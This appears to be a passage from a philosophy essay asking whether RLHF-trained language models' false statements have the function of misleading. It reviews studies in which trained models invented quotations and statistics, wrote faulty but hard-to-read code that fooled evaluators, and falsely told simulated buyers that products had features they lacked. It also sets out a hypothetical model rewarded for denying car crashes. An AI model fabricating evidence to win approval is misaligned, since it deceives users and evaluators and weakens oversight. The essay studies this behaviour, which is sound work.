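Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the further effect can involve the truth. They distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next piece of text, from the *ultimate* functions it performs by doing so. In their simplest example, judges rank answers only by how much truth and falsehood they contain, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. Internal states that carry information about the world help the model give the preferred answers. Training selects these states for that reason, so they acquire the function of tracking the world, even if the model still makes mistakes.

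In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod objects that it would be odd for a "relatively marginal procedure" to determine whether a model's states are about the world. GPT-3 was already impressive as a chatbot before any fine-tuning, and people ask whether models mean anything because their performance is impressive.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and meaning are separate. Many simple organisms have states that are about the world, and a complex system might produce impressive output without having any. A stage of training that adds little ability can still change what counts as success. In a 2026 blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they also note that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, which makes it harder to call marginal.

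The reply seems right about functions. If a drongo could already copy alarm calls perfectly before it learned to use them to steal food, the learning would barely improve its mimicry, but it would give the calls a new purpose.

It is less clear that the new purpose of a model's answers is truth. Real judges can only reward what seems true to them, which helps explain why *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds that fine-tuning directs a model's states toward human beliefs. The difference between seeming true and being true matters little where judges can easily check an answer, because a false answer will usually not seem true to them, but it matters more where judges are easy to fool.

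### Answers that convinced the evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that are hard to check quickly. They separated three things a reward might track: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and how it is rated by the automatic scorer that stands in for people during training.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a computer program. The team trained the models against automatic scorers, then had people judge the answers the models gave to 250 questions per task before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each argument. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts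 and did not know which version of a model had written each answer.

| Task and scorer | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, scorer trained for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general scorer | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

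The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. People approved more answers, although correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes the training signal as a flawed stand-in that inadvertently rewards human cognitive biases.

Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. When asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the original model gave a vague argument for the wrong answer. The trained model supported the same answer with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator agreed because of the figures. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the resulting model misled people far less often when it was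 wrong.

Suppose that invented statistics make judges accept wrong answers, and that training therefore makes the model more likely to invent them. The next invented statistic then exists partly because the model's earlier ones misled somebody. The same kind of history gives a capuchin's false alarm its function. There is a weaker case for saying that a lie the model merely imitates has the function of misleading, because the original lies' effect on buyers shaped the model only indirectly.

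Wen and colleagues' models do not quite have this history, however. No person judged their answers during training. The scorers for the passages had been trained on people's reactions to other texts, and the scorer for the programs checked whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The team chose this check because a pilot study showed that people rely on a few simple tests. Its results matched people's judgments nearly as well as those judgments matched one another. Even so, training kept the faulty programs because they passed two tests. The programs fooled the students only afterward, as with the breeder's lizard and the hawk.

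In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found more serious problems in the code. During training, the scorers for the passage task never saw the passage. The model saw only the beginning, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases was not enough to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general scorer, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

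They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the score rose. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so their result weakens the original finding but does not refute all of it. They also accept that rewarding human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed products trained on users' reactions.

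In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues respond that shortened texts are common in this kind of training, and that they withheld the passage from the scorer because real judges often have no time to check an answer against a long source. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of hurried judges. But a scorer without the passage can only favour whatever sounds plausible. It can't favour a wrong answer over a right one for being misleading, so the training may have selected for persuasive arguments whether or not they were true.

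### Whether misleading was only a by-product

A general objection is that training rewards approval, which true answers win too. When a judge approves a false answer, the judge's mistake may therefore be a by-product, like the sound the heart makes as it pumps blood.

One reply is that a wrong answer may win approval by producing a false belief, whereas the heart does not circulate blood by thumping. If an answer is rewarded because it makes the judge believe it, then producing that belief is one of its functions, according to Millikan's principle about chains of effects.

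But Krstić's example of the father who is wrong about the keys shows that this is not enough. The father's words are for producing a belief that happens to be false, but they are not for misleading, because he would have said the same thing for the same reason if the keys had been there. Similarly, a model might have a single habit of arguing persuasively for whatever answer it has picked. The habit would be for convincing people, and it would be incidental that some of the answers were wrong. The model that always chose the same letter looks like an example.

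The objection is weaker if the model has a separate habit for cases in which the truth would not win approval. By analogy, a student who writes confidently in every exam may have earned marks that way mostly when her answers were correct. But a student who invents references only when she doesn't know the answer can have earned marks that way only by fooling examiners, so honest successes can't explain why she still does it.

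To find out which kind of habit a model has, researchers could train copies of it on the same prompts, some with judges who know the facts and others with judges who don't. If invented evidence became more common only with the uninformed judges, it would have spread because it fooled them. If it became just as common with the informed judges, they must have liked something else about the answers, such as the style. Researchers could also check whether the inventions appear mainly where an honest answer would have scored badly.

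In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win sales in simulated markets. They found that a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, even when they had told the models to stay truthful. The paper leaves open whether the deception produced the extra sales. Livelier writing may have produced them, with exaggeration as a side effect.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, come closer to a test. They trained a shopping chatbot that could see the prices and features of three products. Another language model simulated the buyers, who had to ask the chatbot for this information. In one version of the training, buyers rated the chatbot right after deciding. In another, they first learned whether their purchase met their needs.

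Liang and colleagues scored each outcome at 0 if the buyer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked what the buyer required, and otherwise at the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the buyer paid. When buyers rated the chatbot immediately, before learning the outcome, satisfaction rose during training while this score fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the products had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them had it, while the chatbot trained on ratings given after buyers learned the outcome said truthfully that none did.

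The false claims therefore seem to have been rewarded only while buyers still believed them. This is good evidence that the false beliefs helped to explain why training favoured the claims, but it is not conclusive, because the later ratings could penalise bad purchases but not harmless falsehoods. Another limitation is that the buyers were simulated, so the claims persisted because of their effect on a program rather than on people.

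### One sentence with two training histories

Consider two models that both continue the note about the crash with "Never been in an accident." One has had only pretraining. The other had the same pretraining and was then rewarded whenever a buyer came to believe that a car had never been in a crash. If the developer chose these rewards to sell damaged cars, that purpose would be enough to make the denial misleading. So suppose the developer only wanted to reassure buyers of sound cars, and never noticed that some of the sellers' notes recorded crashes.

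When a note describes a sound car, the pretrained model might already deny any accident 99 per cent of the time, so the rewards can hardly increase that rate. When a note records a crash, the rewards might raise the rate of denial from 60 to 92 per cent. Nearly all of the increase then came from cases in which a buyer believed a false denial, so the model became more likely to deny recorded crashes because such denials misled people. This is true even if someone describes the result as a single habit of reassuring buyers.

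There is therefore a good case that the rewarded model's sentence has the function of misleading, although its developer never wanted that. If so, the sentence deceives any buyer who believes it. Training gives the pretrained model's sentence no such function, even if that sentence fools just as many people.

The difference would remain even if the two models had identical weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine that pretraining alone, by coincidence, gives one model exactly the weights that another acquired through pretraining and post-training. They hold that any states connected to the world through preference tuning in one model would lack that connection in the other. By the same reasoning, both models could write the denial equally often while only one wrote it to mislead, in the same sense that a chameleon turns green to hide.

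The exact reward also matters. If the developer had rewarded the model whenever buyers believed an advertisement, whatever it said, admitting to a crash would probably have earned at least as much reward as denying one, since buyers have little reason to doubt such an admission. If buyers had reacted only after a mechanic inspected the car, the denials would have lost their advantage.
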